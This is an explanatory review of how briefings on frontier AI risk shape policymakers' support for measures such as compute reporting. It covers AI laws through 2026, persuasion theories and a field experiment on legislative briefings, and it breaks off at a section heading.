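# How briefings on frontier AI risk affect policymakers' support for AI governance measures

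## Briefings, policymakers and the measures they are asked to support

A briefing on frontier AI risk is a meeting, demonstration or short document meant to inform a policymaker about the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Policymakers here include elected legislators, officials and their staff. Campaign groups, AI companies, researchers and government agencies all give such briefings, and many of them hope the briefing will lead to a signature, a speech or a vote for a new rule. The evidence supports only the limited conclusion that briefings can win policymakers' attention and some public support from them. Hardly anyone has measured how briefings affect support for a particular AI rule, and a policymaker who signs a general statement of concern may still oppose a bill that imposes costs on domestic companies.

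The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* follows the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* in sorting frontier AI risks into misuse (such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon), malfunction (which includes people losing control of a system), and systemic effects (such as mass job loss). These risks differ so much that the effect of a briefing on AI-assisted hacking may not carry over to a briefing on job losses, or the reverse.

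### Who briefs, and what they ask for

The clearest example of a briefing is the advocacy meeting, in which a campaign group gets half an hour with a legislator or an aide to explain the danger and make a request. The campaign group ControlAI has briefed many British parliamentarians this way, and asks for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

Company briefings are harder to classify, because a developer usually knows its own models better than anyone in government does but also has a financial stake in the rules. Sometimes a company makes its request openly. Anthropic published a transparency framework in 2025 as a recommendation to legislators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine state, European and industry schemes for frontier AI. Sometimes the government makes the request. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 model to the US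 government before the launch in June 2026, and the government then asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners.

Agency staff mostly describe a threat and leave legislators to decide what laws to pass. Some of their briefings are classified, so a legislator cannot repeat in public what changed their mind, and outside researchers cannot check it. More of the evidence about AI may reach legislators in classified briefings in future. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks.

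A live demonstration, in which the policymaker watches a model behave in the worrying way, can accompany any of these, with or without a request. Hearings are different because legislators run them, choose the witnesses and perform for an audience, so a hearing may be as much a result of their interest in AI as a cause of it.

Some written reports only inform policymakers, while others also recommend measures. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a short explainer on Order 14409 from the Congressional Research Service, which by custom makes no recommendations. Conner's article covers the same order and calls on Congress to hold hearings immediately and write a law allowing the executive to temporarily restrict a model, subject to court review.

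A legislator who signs a statement at the end of a meeting might do so because of the information presented or because someone asked politely in person. Most campaign meetings include both information and a request, so the number of signatures cannot show how much each contributed.

### From attention to law

There are roughly six steps between a briefing and a rule. A policymaker pays attention, comes to believe that the risk is real or large, privately favours some measure, takes a public position (for instance by cosponsoring a bill, which means adding their name to a colleague's proposal), and votes for the measure. If enough others also vote for it and a president or governor signs it, the measure becomes a rule.

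Many legislators can drop out between being approached and publicly supporting a measure. In a hypothetical campaign that approaches 100 members, 40 take the meeting, 20 come away thinking the risk more serious, 10 privately favour a particular rule and 5 say so in public. The campaign could truthfully report the 40 meetings and a sceptic the 5 public supporters, but neither figure predicts how the chamber will vote. Five supporters may be enough if one of them chairs the right committee. Legislators also don't have to go through these steps in order. One can cosponsor a bill as a favour to a friend while holding no view on the risk.

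Nearly every step from briefing to policy has failed in some real case. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. This got the White House's attention and clearly made officials take the danger more seriously. CSIS recounts that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which future models would be released only once "they've been proven safe". But the order the president signed in June set up only a voluntary scheme.

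Specialists, too, can know about a risk without backing strong rules. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts on AI technology and policy to rate 11 categories of measure. They used a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can revise its answers. The experts rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may act as the least promising categories, and voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. They were judging feasibility as well as desirability, so a low rating may mean that they liked a measure but thought it could not pass. They also answered in January and February 2025, long before Mythos. Still, the ranking suggests that expertise does not lead directly to support for strict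 rules.

Public support can also stall before a floor vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in Congress but none had reached the House floor.

A bill that passes a legislature can still be vetoed or changed before it becomes law. California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, a bill with strict duties for developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that it be amended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) records her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version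 of the act lacks the first version's requirement for outside evaluations and its protections for whistleblowers, so a legislator whom a briefing had persuaded to vote for RAISE because of the outside evaluations would have got a law without them.

### Compute reporting, the running example

"Support for AI regulation" is too vague to measure well, so it helps to keep one definite rule in view. Compute reporting is a good candidate. It is a duty to tell a government about training runs, or computing clusters, above a set size. Compute here means the amount of calculation that goes into a model, in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of the kind that computers do on decimal numbers. The thresholds count a total over the whole of training. (The CSIS comparison glosses the unit as operations per second, which is a slip; that would be the speed of a machine.)

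For the usual kind of language model a simple estimate works well enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

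Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is between a threshold of 10²⁵ and one of 10²⁶. To cross the higher threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those the estimate should count only the active parameters. It should also add the compute used in later rounds of training, such as reinforcement learning.

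Moving the compute threshold by a factor of ten greatly changes how many models it covers. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish the compute used for their newest models and outsiders have to guess, which is one of the arguments for compute reporting.

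Compute is an appealing yardstick because a developer knows the figure before the model exists, whereas nobody knows for sure what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. The main objection is that a model's size can be a poor guide to its danger. In his veto message on S.B. 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The Chinese company DeepSeek strengthened the objection in January 2025 with R1, a strong model with a reported cost of only about $6 million. A policymaker can therefore accept everything a briefer says about the risk and still think that compute is the wrong thing for developers to report.

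### The law so far

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, created the first such duty in the United States. It required companies to report to the federal government any training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, their security measures and safety test results for those runs, and very large computing clusters. Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. Most of the state bills adopted the 10²⁶ threshold. The negotiators of the EU's AI Act had the order as a benchmark when they settled on a lower threshold.

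| Rule | Compute threshold | What a developer must disclose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large training runs, security measures, safety-test results, large clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest tier | Notice to the European Commission that a model meets the threshold; serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
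| California S.B. 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A public safety framework; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Same as California | Disclosures filed with the state; a public safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | None | Nothing compulsory | In force |

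Only the EU's law requires compute reporting in the strict sense. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, and the EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models that it considers a systemic risk. California and New York use compute to decide which developers their laws cover, then impose other requirements. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's S.B. 53 applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. These developers must provide documents and incident reports. New York dropped a separate test based on training costs of $100 million from its final text to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

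Federal law does not require developers to report compute. Order 14409 lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cyberattack capabilities. Under its text in the Federal Register, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the detailed framework that followed in August was still unpublished in mid-October.

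Commentators disagree about how voluntary this is in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the result licensing in all but name. This is a persuasive description of the pressure on companies, but an analysis at Just Security concludes that the administration could not lawfully require licences without authority under an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

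This history matters for any American study of briefings because a Republican who backs compute reporting would be supporting the return of part of an executive order that their own president campaigned against. A European legislator who backs compute reporting would only be defending current law.

### Milder and stronger measures

Compute reporting is one of the milder measures that briefers ask for, and voluntary promises are milder still. For example, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

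Compulsory audits require outsiders to test a developer's models or check its claims. California's legislators added an audit requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version, while Illinois kept one in its S.B. 315. Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. Shutdown powers let a government switch off a model or oblige a company to do so. S.B. 1047 had such a clause, but CSIS found none in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The most restrictive measure is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task.

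The state record suggests that stricter measures meet more resistance. In Washington, the range of proposals has recently widened. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier bills under consideration on 4 December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. None of them is law. A briefing that won votes for a reporting duty could easily win none for a licensing requirement, so a finding that briefings "raise support for regulation" is of little use unless it specifies which regulation.

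### How to tell whether a briefing worked

In the invented campaign above, 5 of the 40 members who took the meeting (12.5 per cent) made a public statement. If only 1 of the 60 who declined (under 2 per cent) did the same, the meeting might still not explain all of this large difference. Members who accept a meeting about AI risk are likely to be the ones who already worried about it, and some of the 5 might have spoken up anyway. This is self-selection, which means that people chose whether to get the treatment, and whatever made them choose it may also explain what they did next.

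Random assignment deals with the problem by letting chance decide who is offered a briefing. For example, a researcher could draw 100 of 200 legislators by lot and offer them a briefing. The other 100 would get no offer, or a briefing on an unrelated subject, and serve as a control group, which shows what would have happened without the treatment. Because the groups are drawn by lot, they should be similar on average in party, seniority and prior worry about AI. The researcher then has to compare everyone who received an offer with everyone who did not, because leaving out the legislators who never attended would reintroduce self-selection.

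If 30 of the 100 people in the first group later support a bill and 20 of the 100 in the control group do, the effect is 10 percentage points. It could also be called a 50 per cent increase, which is true but sounds larger. With groups this small, chance alone can produce sizeable gaps. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 points below zero to 22 points above it, so the study could not rule out that the briefing had no effect. Larger groups would narrow that range, but parliaments have too few members for researchers to recruit more.

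Legislators also talk to each other. If briefed members pass on what they heard, the control group's support shifts too, and the measured difference understates the briefing's effect. Researchers can reduce this problem, known as spillover, with a survey experiment, which shows different texts to randomly chosen respondents and compares their answers straight away. However, politicians risk nothing by answering a questionnaire. A field experiment randomly assigns briefings in real political life and records what politicians then do, which is closer to what campaigners want to know but much harder to arrange.

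## Why information might raise or lower support

A briefing can change several beliefs at once, and some of their effects on support may cancel out. A legislator who watches an AI model break into a computer network may become more worried about AI but less convinced that making developers report how much computation they use would help. Social scientists have several explanations of how information affects opinion, but most come from research on ordinary citizens and older technologies, such as nuclear power and genetically modified food. Applying them to legislators and frontier AI takes some guesswork.

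### A simple model of support

A small model makes the accounts easier to compare. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a policymaker supports a measure if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability policymakers give to a disaster, r is the share of that risk they think the measure would remove (their efficacy belief), L is the loss from a disaster, and C is the cost of the measure. L and C need the same unit, such as billions of dollars.

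Take compute reporting, with a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 5. Before the briefing, the policymaker puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and thinks reporting would remove 5 per cent of the risk:

0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 2.5

That is less than 5, so they oppose the measure. If a briefing raises p to 15 per cent and changes nothing else, they support it:

0.15 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 7.5

But a thorough briefing probably does change something else. If the briefer explains how much harm could come from models below the reporting threshold, the policymaker may decide that reporting would remove only 2 per cent of the risk:

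0.15 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 3

Now they oppose reporting again, even though their estimate of the chance of a disaster has tripled. A researcher would record a large effect by asking them about the risk, but no effect by looking at their vote.

The same policymaker may now be more open to a stricter rule. Suppose they think licensing would remove 30 per cent of the risk at a cost of 40. The briefing raises the benefit from 15 to 45, so they now favour licensing while still opposing the milder measure. In the model, the greater resistance to stricter bills could mean that perceived costs rise faster than perceived benefits as bills become stricter.

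Nobody in a legislature does this multiplication, and much of C is political, such as an angry donor or a party leader who wants the bill to fail. The model can include those costs, but it leaves out the possibility that one number may affect another. A policymaker who dislikes the cost of a rule might, for that reason alone, decide that the danger is small.

### The knowledge-deficit account

The simplest theory, which comes from research on the public understanding of science, is that people fail to support a measure because they lack the facts, so giving them the facts will raise their support. *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden et al., 2016) traces the theory's influence to work in the 1980s by Jon Miller, who defined scientific literacy as knowing basic terms and facts, the scientific process, and the policy issues that science raises. By that definition, most American adults were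 scientifically illiterate. Many scientists concluded that public resistance to new technology came from ignorance and that education would overcome it.

In the original argument, people who know little about a technology fear it too much, and learning about it calms them. People who brief legislators on AI risk usually assume instead that uninformed people fear the technology too little. Both could be right about different audiences, but evidence that knowledge makes people friendlier to science gives little reason to expect a briefing to increase support for restricting AI. It could even suggest that a briefing would reduce that support.

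The link between knowledge and attitudes is weak. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, reanalysed 193 national surveys from 40 countries, most of which paired a short quiz on scientific facts with questions about whether science does good. Pooling the estimates from each survey, they found that, among people of the same age, sex and education, someone one standard deviation more knowledgeable was on average 0.08 standard deviations more positive about science. If both scores follow a bell curve, a person at the 84th percentile for knowledge would be at about the 53rd for attitude.

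The link between general knowledge and attitudes also varied by subject. The effect was 0.14 for science in general, about zero for genetically modified food, and slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted views of modified food better than general knowledge did. If the same holds for AI, teaching legislators how neural networks work should affect their views of compute reporting less than teaching them about compute reporting itself.

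The link between knowing more science and viewing it more positively is weak but widespread. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries and found the link in every country except Morocco. The standardised effect was 0.158. The measure of knowledge was crude, though, as one of its three questions asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine.

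None of these surveys can show that knowledge causes the attitude, because people who already like science may read more about it, which would be self-selection again. Allum and colleagues deliberately avoided causal claims.

Simis and colleagues offer several reasons why the deficit account survives on such thin evidence. Scientists learn to change their minds when the data change and expect others to do the same. Few of them study communication. Many also think of the public as people unlike themselves. When the team asked scientists at a large American university what "the public" brought to mind, about three-quarters of the coded responses described outsiders, and 18 per cent were openly negative, such as "Most people are idiots". Scientists who thought better of the social sciences relied less on the deficit account, but the correlation was weak and significant only at the 10 per cent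 level.

Their fourth reason, which applies most directly to AI briefings, is that ignorance is a convenient diagnosis with a simple remedy that both parties can accept. A campaign group can schedule briefings, count them and report the total to its donors, but it can do much less about a legislator's distrust of regulators.

Sara Yeo, who co-wrote that critique, has since argued that critics of the deficit account go too far. In *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* (July 2026), Besley and Yeo pointed out that the weak correlations concern textbook facts. They argue that information about risks and benefits, what other people do, one's own ability to act and whom to trust can change beliefs and feelings, even when the communication is one-way. This is a fair point, and it matters here because few briefers spend their time on textbook facts. The surveys refute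 the idea that general scientific education produces agreement, but they don't show what happens when an expert tells a legislator that a particular model can help with a particular attack.

Survey research also links awareness of AI regulation and support for it to different factors. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) mapped the statistical dependencies among survey answers. People's awareness of EU rules was associated with their interest in AI and how actively they looked for information, while their support for regulation was more strongly associated with trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents who saw AI as more of a risk preferred safety-oriented regulation, but differed less from others on who should regulate and at what level. Someone can want AI to be safe without wanting any particular agency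 to collect data on compute use. These findings are also correlations, and they come from citizens rather than policymakers.

### Motivated reasoning and cultural cognition

People may also judge information by whether it fits what they already believe or want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The law professor Dan Kahan and several co-authors developed a version called cultural cognition, arguing that people tend to form beliefs about danger that match the values of their groups. People who favor free markets dislike the idea that an industry is dangerous because it would justify restrictions, and people who resent commercial power like the idea for the same reason.

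Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this theory against the deficit account in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and tested their scientific knowledge and skill with numbers. If ignorance explained low concern, people with higher scores should have worried more, but they worried very slightly less. Values made a far larger difference. People who favoured both social hierarchy and individual self-reliance rated the risk 3.15 on average, while egalitarians who favoured collective responsibility rated it 7.4.

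The gap was also wider among the more knowledgeable. As scores on the knowledge and number tests rose, concern rose slightly in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly in the hierarchical group (−0.12). Kahan and colleagues suggest that agreeing with one's group is sensible for an individual. A worker at an Oklahoma oil refinery can't change the climate by believing in climate change, but could lose friends at work by expressing that belief. More knowledgeable people are better at finding reasons to agree with their group, which could explain the wider gap.

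A legislator has more reason than the refinery worker to get the facts right, because their vote might affect the outcome. But they also have more to lose by breaking with their group, since party leaders and primary voters can end their career. Researchers have run experiments to test how well politicians resist this pressure.

The correlations in the climate survey are tiny, and a survey can't show what happens when people receive new information. An experiment on nanotechnology provides more direct evidence. In late 2006, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, gave about 350 Americans a short paragraph on the technology's possible benefits and another on its possible risks. About 1,500 others read only a neutral definition. Everyone then rated whether the benefits or the risks were greater on a four-point scale, with higher scores more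 favourable to nanotechnology.

| Group | Neutral definition only | With balanced information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

After receiving the information, people with opposite values, who hardly differed at the start, moved in opposite directions, so the average alone suggests no effect. The shifts are small, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to call a result significant when it goes in the predicted direction. The experiment shows that balanced information can divide people on an unfamiliar subject, but it is weak evidence that the division would be large.

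It also shows how self-selection can mislead. Among people who read only the definition, 81 per cent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits greater than its risks, against 47 per cent of the unfamiliar. The familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private guns and gay marriage, which reading about nanotechnology can't have caused. People who worried less about such things were probably also more likely to read about new technology, so the gap doesn't prove that learning about nanotechnology makes people favour it.

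Later researchers have cast doubt on the theory's claim that reasoning ability makes bias worse. In a well-known experiment, Kahan and three colleagues asked people to interpret a table of results from an imaginary study. People who compared the biggest numbers instead of the proportions would get the wrong answer. For example, crime might have fallen in 200 cities with a gun-control law and risen in 80, while it fell in 100 cities without one and rose in 20. The law looks effective if you compare 200 with 100, but crime fell in only 71 per cent of the cities with the law, against 83 per cent of those without. People who were good with numbers generally avoided this mistake, except when the right answer was unfavourable to their political side.

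Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five contested subjects, including gun control and taxes. Numerical skill improved people's accuracy by the same amount whether or not they liked the correct answer. On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the bias appeared mainly among people who were worse with numbers. Most earlier attempts to replicate the original result had also failed, although one Australian team succeeded.

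People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. The evidence therefore supported the bias itself, but not the idea that more able people are more prone to it. However, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no sign of the bias among 1,114 people who interpreted data on masks, lockdowns and vaccines, which were among the most partisan topics at the time.

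It is therefore important for briefers to know how far AI has become a matter of group loyalty. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, left–right ideology was a poor predictor of which regulations people preferred. If that is also true of legislators, a briefing on AI meets less partisan resistance than one on climate change. This may change, especially in the United States, where compute reporting already has a partisan history. It is also unclear which way the parties would split, since a conservative who dislikes regulating companies may still care a great deal about Chinese hackers.

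For topics where values divide people, Kahan and colleagues recommend using messengers from different cultural groups and presenting policies in ways that fit different values. For example, a retired general and a consumer advocate could give the same facts about AI to different legislators. If the deficit account is right, the choice of messenger should make little difference.

### Framing

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations weigh more than others. Scholars in many fields use the word, but Druckman (2001), in *Implications of Framing Effects*, complains that its meaning is seldom precise and consistent. For briefings, it is useful to separate equivalency frames, which put the same content in different words, from emphasis frames, which draw attention to different considerations, as *Framing Theory* does.

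The standard example of equivalency framing comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes, one with a certain result and the other a gamble with the same average result. Most people chose the certain option when told it would "save 200", but most preferred the gamble when told that under the certain option "400 will die", although the outcomes were identical. A briefer could similarly describe the same risk as a 5 per cent chance of disaster or a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one. In the model, p is the same in both cases, so a perfectly consistent policymaker would ignore the difference.

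Emphasis frames are more common in politics, and a reasonable person can respond to them. One briefer might present compute reporting as early warning of a dangerous model, while another calls it a burden on American companies in a race with China. Both considerations are relevant, and neither briefer has to say anything false. In the earlier example, a policymaker who had raised p to 15 per cent valued reporting at 7.5. If talk of China then makes them think the cost is 8 instead of 5, they oppose the bill without having changed their mind about the danger. Competition with China can also be an argument for reporting, because a government that knows where the largest training runs are can better protect them from foreign spies.

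If framing matters most, the choice of argument should change support even when the facts stay the same. The main objection is that most experiments show people one frame on a subject they seldom think about, while politicians hear from both sides. Amsalem and Zoizner's (2020) meta-analysis of political experiments, *Real, but Limited*, found that framing has an effect, but a limited one. On a heated subject, framing may have no effect at all. In an experiment summarised in *Framing Effects*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) tested arguments on Swiss voters during a bitter referendum on immigration. The voters relied on their existing party loyalties regardless of which side the argument supported.

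A clever frame should raise support for an AI measure most when few legislators have heard of it, and less once the parties have taken sides. Researchers have also tested AI frames on citizens, who have less reason than legislators to know the opposing arguments.

### Alarm without a remedy

Campaigners on AI risk often have to decide how frightening to be. Research on fear appeals, messages that use alarm to change behaviour, comes mainly from public health. In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed what became one of its main theories, the extended parallel process model. In this model, people first judge how bad a threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor, they stop paying attention. Otherwise, they consider whether anything would help and whether they could do it. Those who believe they can do something that would help tend to deal with the danger, while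 the rest tend to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting whoever brought it up.

A legislator may answer no because they doubt that a rule would work, or because they think it would work but see no way to pass it. A junior member of the minority party could be fully convinced that compute reporting would work and still conclude that nothing can be done. For this member, the most useful part of a briefing might be the name of a committee chair who is looking for cosponsors.

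Researchers could test this theory against the support model. In the model, a policymaker who thinks reporting is useless opposes it but still believes that the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. If Witte is right, they may also start to believe that the danger is smaller than the briefer claimed, because that belief is more comfortable. Researchers would need to ask about the risk and the remedy separately, and ask again some weeks later. It would also help to record who turned down a second meeting.

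The evidence that fear backfires is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. In a large 2015 meta-analysis of fear appeals, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages were persuasive on average. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do, and the team found no conditions under which they reliably backfired. But most of them concerned things like smoking or cancer screening, where a frightened person can act right away. A legislator who has just heard about losing control of AI has no such option and can easily turn to other issues. The health results therefore may not carry over to AI briefings, though alarm won't necessarily backfire either.

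It is harder for a briefer to win support for compute reporting honestly, because reporting by itself probably removes only a small share of the risk, since a government that receives a report still has to act on it. A briefer who exaggerates what reporting can do might win a legislator's vote but lose their trust when someone else explains its limits.

### Why the source matters

The theory of informational lobbying deals with that trust, starting from the observation that lobbyists know more than legislators but want something from them. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published an influential model of a well-informed person advising someone with different goals. In the model, when the adviser can say anything without penalty, the advice conveys less the further apart their goals are, because a listener who knows what the adviser wants will discount what they hear.

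How much they should discount it depends on how often the source would give the same warning if there were no danger. Suppose a legislator starts with a 5 per cent belief that some AI danger is real, and hears a warning from a campaigner who would give it with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it weren't. It helps to imagine 1,000 such dangers, of which 50 are real and 950 are not. The campaigner warns about 45 of the real ones and 570 of the others. So only 45 of the 615 warnings are correct, about 7 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

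(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.615 ≈ 0.07

Now take a government scientist who is just as likely to warn of a real danger but gives a false alarm with probability 0.1:

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 0.32

The campaigner and the scientist use the same words and slides, but the campaigner raises the legislator's belief from 5 to about 7 per cent, while the scientist raises it to about 32 per cent. If the legislator thinks reporting would remove 5 per cent of the risk, its benefit is about 3.7 after the campaigner's warning, which is less than the cost of 5, and about 16 after the scientist's, which is more. A source certain to give the warning whether or not the risk was real would leave the belief at 5 per cent.

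People who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to work for a group that campaigns about it, and they would often sincerely warn policymakers about the danger even if they were wrong. A second campaigner with the same evidence adds little, because if one is mistaken, the other probably is too.

Briefers can make their warnings more credible in several ways. They can show evidence that would be hard to produce if the danger were imaginary, which is the best argument for live demonstrations, provided that the legislator trusts the demonstration. They can admit what counts against their case. They can also give up revenue. A developer that holds back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, loses sales, which is better evidence than a press release. A sceptic could answer that the publicity was worth more than the sales, or that large companies welcome rules that would burden smaller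 rivals.

Differences in source credibility also make evidence for motivated reasoning harder to interpret. If Republicans trust one expert, Democrats trust another, and each side thinks the other's expert would raise the alarm regardless, the two sides could move apart after hearing both experts even if everyone updated their beliefs rationally. To distinguish this from motivated reasoning, a researcher would need a source that both sides trusted equally or a direct measure of how much each legislator trusted the source.

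Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is the strongest objection to the theory that they gain influence by informing legislators. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying is better understood as a subsidy, in which lobbyists give allied legislators research, draft text and speeches that the legislators' own staff have no time to produce. If so, a briefing on AI could lead to a bill without changing anyone's beliefs, and a questionnaire about beliefs would not detect this effect.

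### What would tell the accounts apart

These accounts can all be partly true, and an average effect near zero would fit several of them. The briefing may have done nothing, or it may have moved two parties in opposite directions, as the nanotechnology text did with people holding two different sets of values. Telling these possibilities apart takes a larger study. With 100 briefed legislators and 100 controls, split evenly between two parties, the margin of error on the difference between the parties' responses is about twice that on the overall effect, or roughly 24 percentage points either way in the earlier example. Few legislatures are large enough to reduce that margin much, so the most useful evidence may come from recording votes and also asking separately about perceived risk, efficacy and trust.

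| Account | Prediction for a briefing on frontier risk | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | Support rises with what policymakers learn, most among those who knew least, whoever gives the briefing | They learn and remember the facts, but their support doesn't change |
| Motivated reasoning and cultural cognition | The same balanced briefing moves people with opposing values apart, at least where AI has become a partisan subject | Both sides move in the same direction by similar amounts, even on a measure that their parties dispute |
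| Framing | Support depends on whether the briefer stresses safety, security or competition, with the facts unchanged | Different emphases produce the same support, including on measures few policymakers have heard of |
| Fear appeals | Alarm raises support when a workable measure comes with it; without one, policymakers avoid the subject or play down the risk | Alarm without a remedy raises concern and action just as much, and the effect lasts |
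| Informational lobbying | The same warning has more effect from a source that would rarely give a false alarm, or with evidence that is hard to fake | Policymakers respond equally to a source they expect to warn regardless and to one they consider impartial |

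## Field experiments that gave officials information at random

The closest test of what a briefing does took place in 2015 in the lower house of a Southern US state. Adam Zelizer, then a political science graduate student, had the chamber leaders' permission to work as an unpaid intern for its Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs. He briefed 76 of the 99 members on bills he had picked at random, then checked the public record to see which bills they supported.

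### What the intern's briefings did

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, took 16 bills, nearly all the veterans' legislation of that session, and randomly chose four for each legislator. In private meetings, he gave the legislator a one-page report on each of the four bills and explained the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. One bill, for example, concerned a state scholarship that stopped paying once a student had taken 120 credit hours. Students training to be military officers must take extra courses, so they could reach the limit two semesters early. The bill would have exempted those courses, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year.

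Zelizer recalled in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that the discussion took about 15 minutes for all four bills. He told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he didn't discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted. The comparison therefore separates the effect of information from that of persuasion better than a campaign meeting can. All 76 members agreed to meet, which leaves almost no room for self-selection. He saw 74 in person, briefed one by phone and briefed another's assistant.

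Zelizer got round the shortage of legislators by treating each combination of a member and a bill as one observation. That gave him 1,216 pairs, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Members cosponsored the bill in 41 of the briefed pairs (13.5 per cent) and 74 of the others (8.1 per cent), a difference of 5.4 percentage points. A rough standard error, treating the pairs as independent, is:

√(0.135 × 0.865 ÷ 304 + 0.081 × 0.919 ÷ 912) ≈ 0.022

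The 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 1.1 to 9.6 points. Zelizer's own estimate, adjusted for differences between members and between bills, was 5.0 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 8.4. The briefings very probably raised cosponsorship, but the true effect could be anywhere from a slight increase to a doubling.

Without briefings, the 304 pairs would have produced about 25 signatures instead of 41, so the 76 meetings added about 16, or one for every five meetings. The rate Zelizer gave in the interview, one convert for every 20 legislators, is lower because it is for a single bill, and each meeting covered four.

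### Who changed their minds

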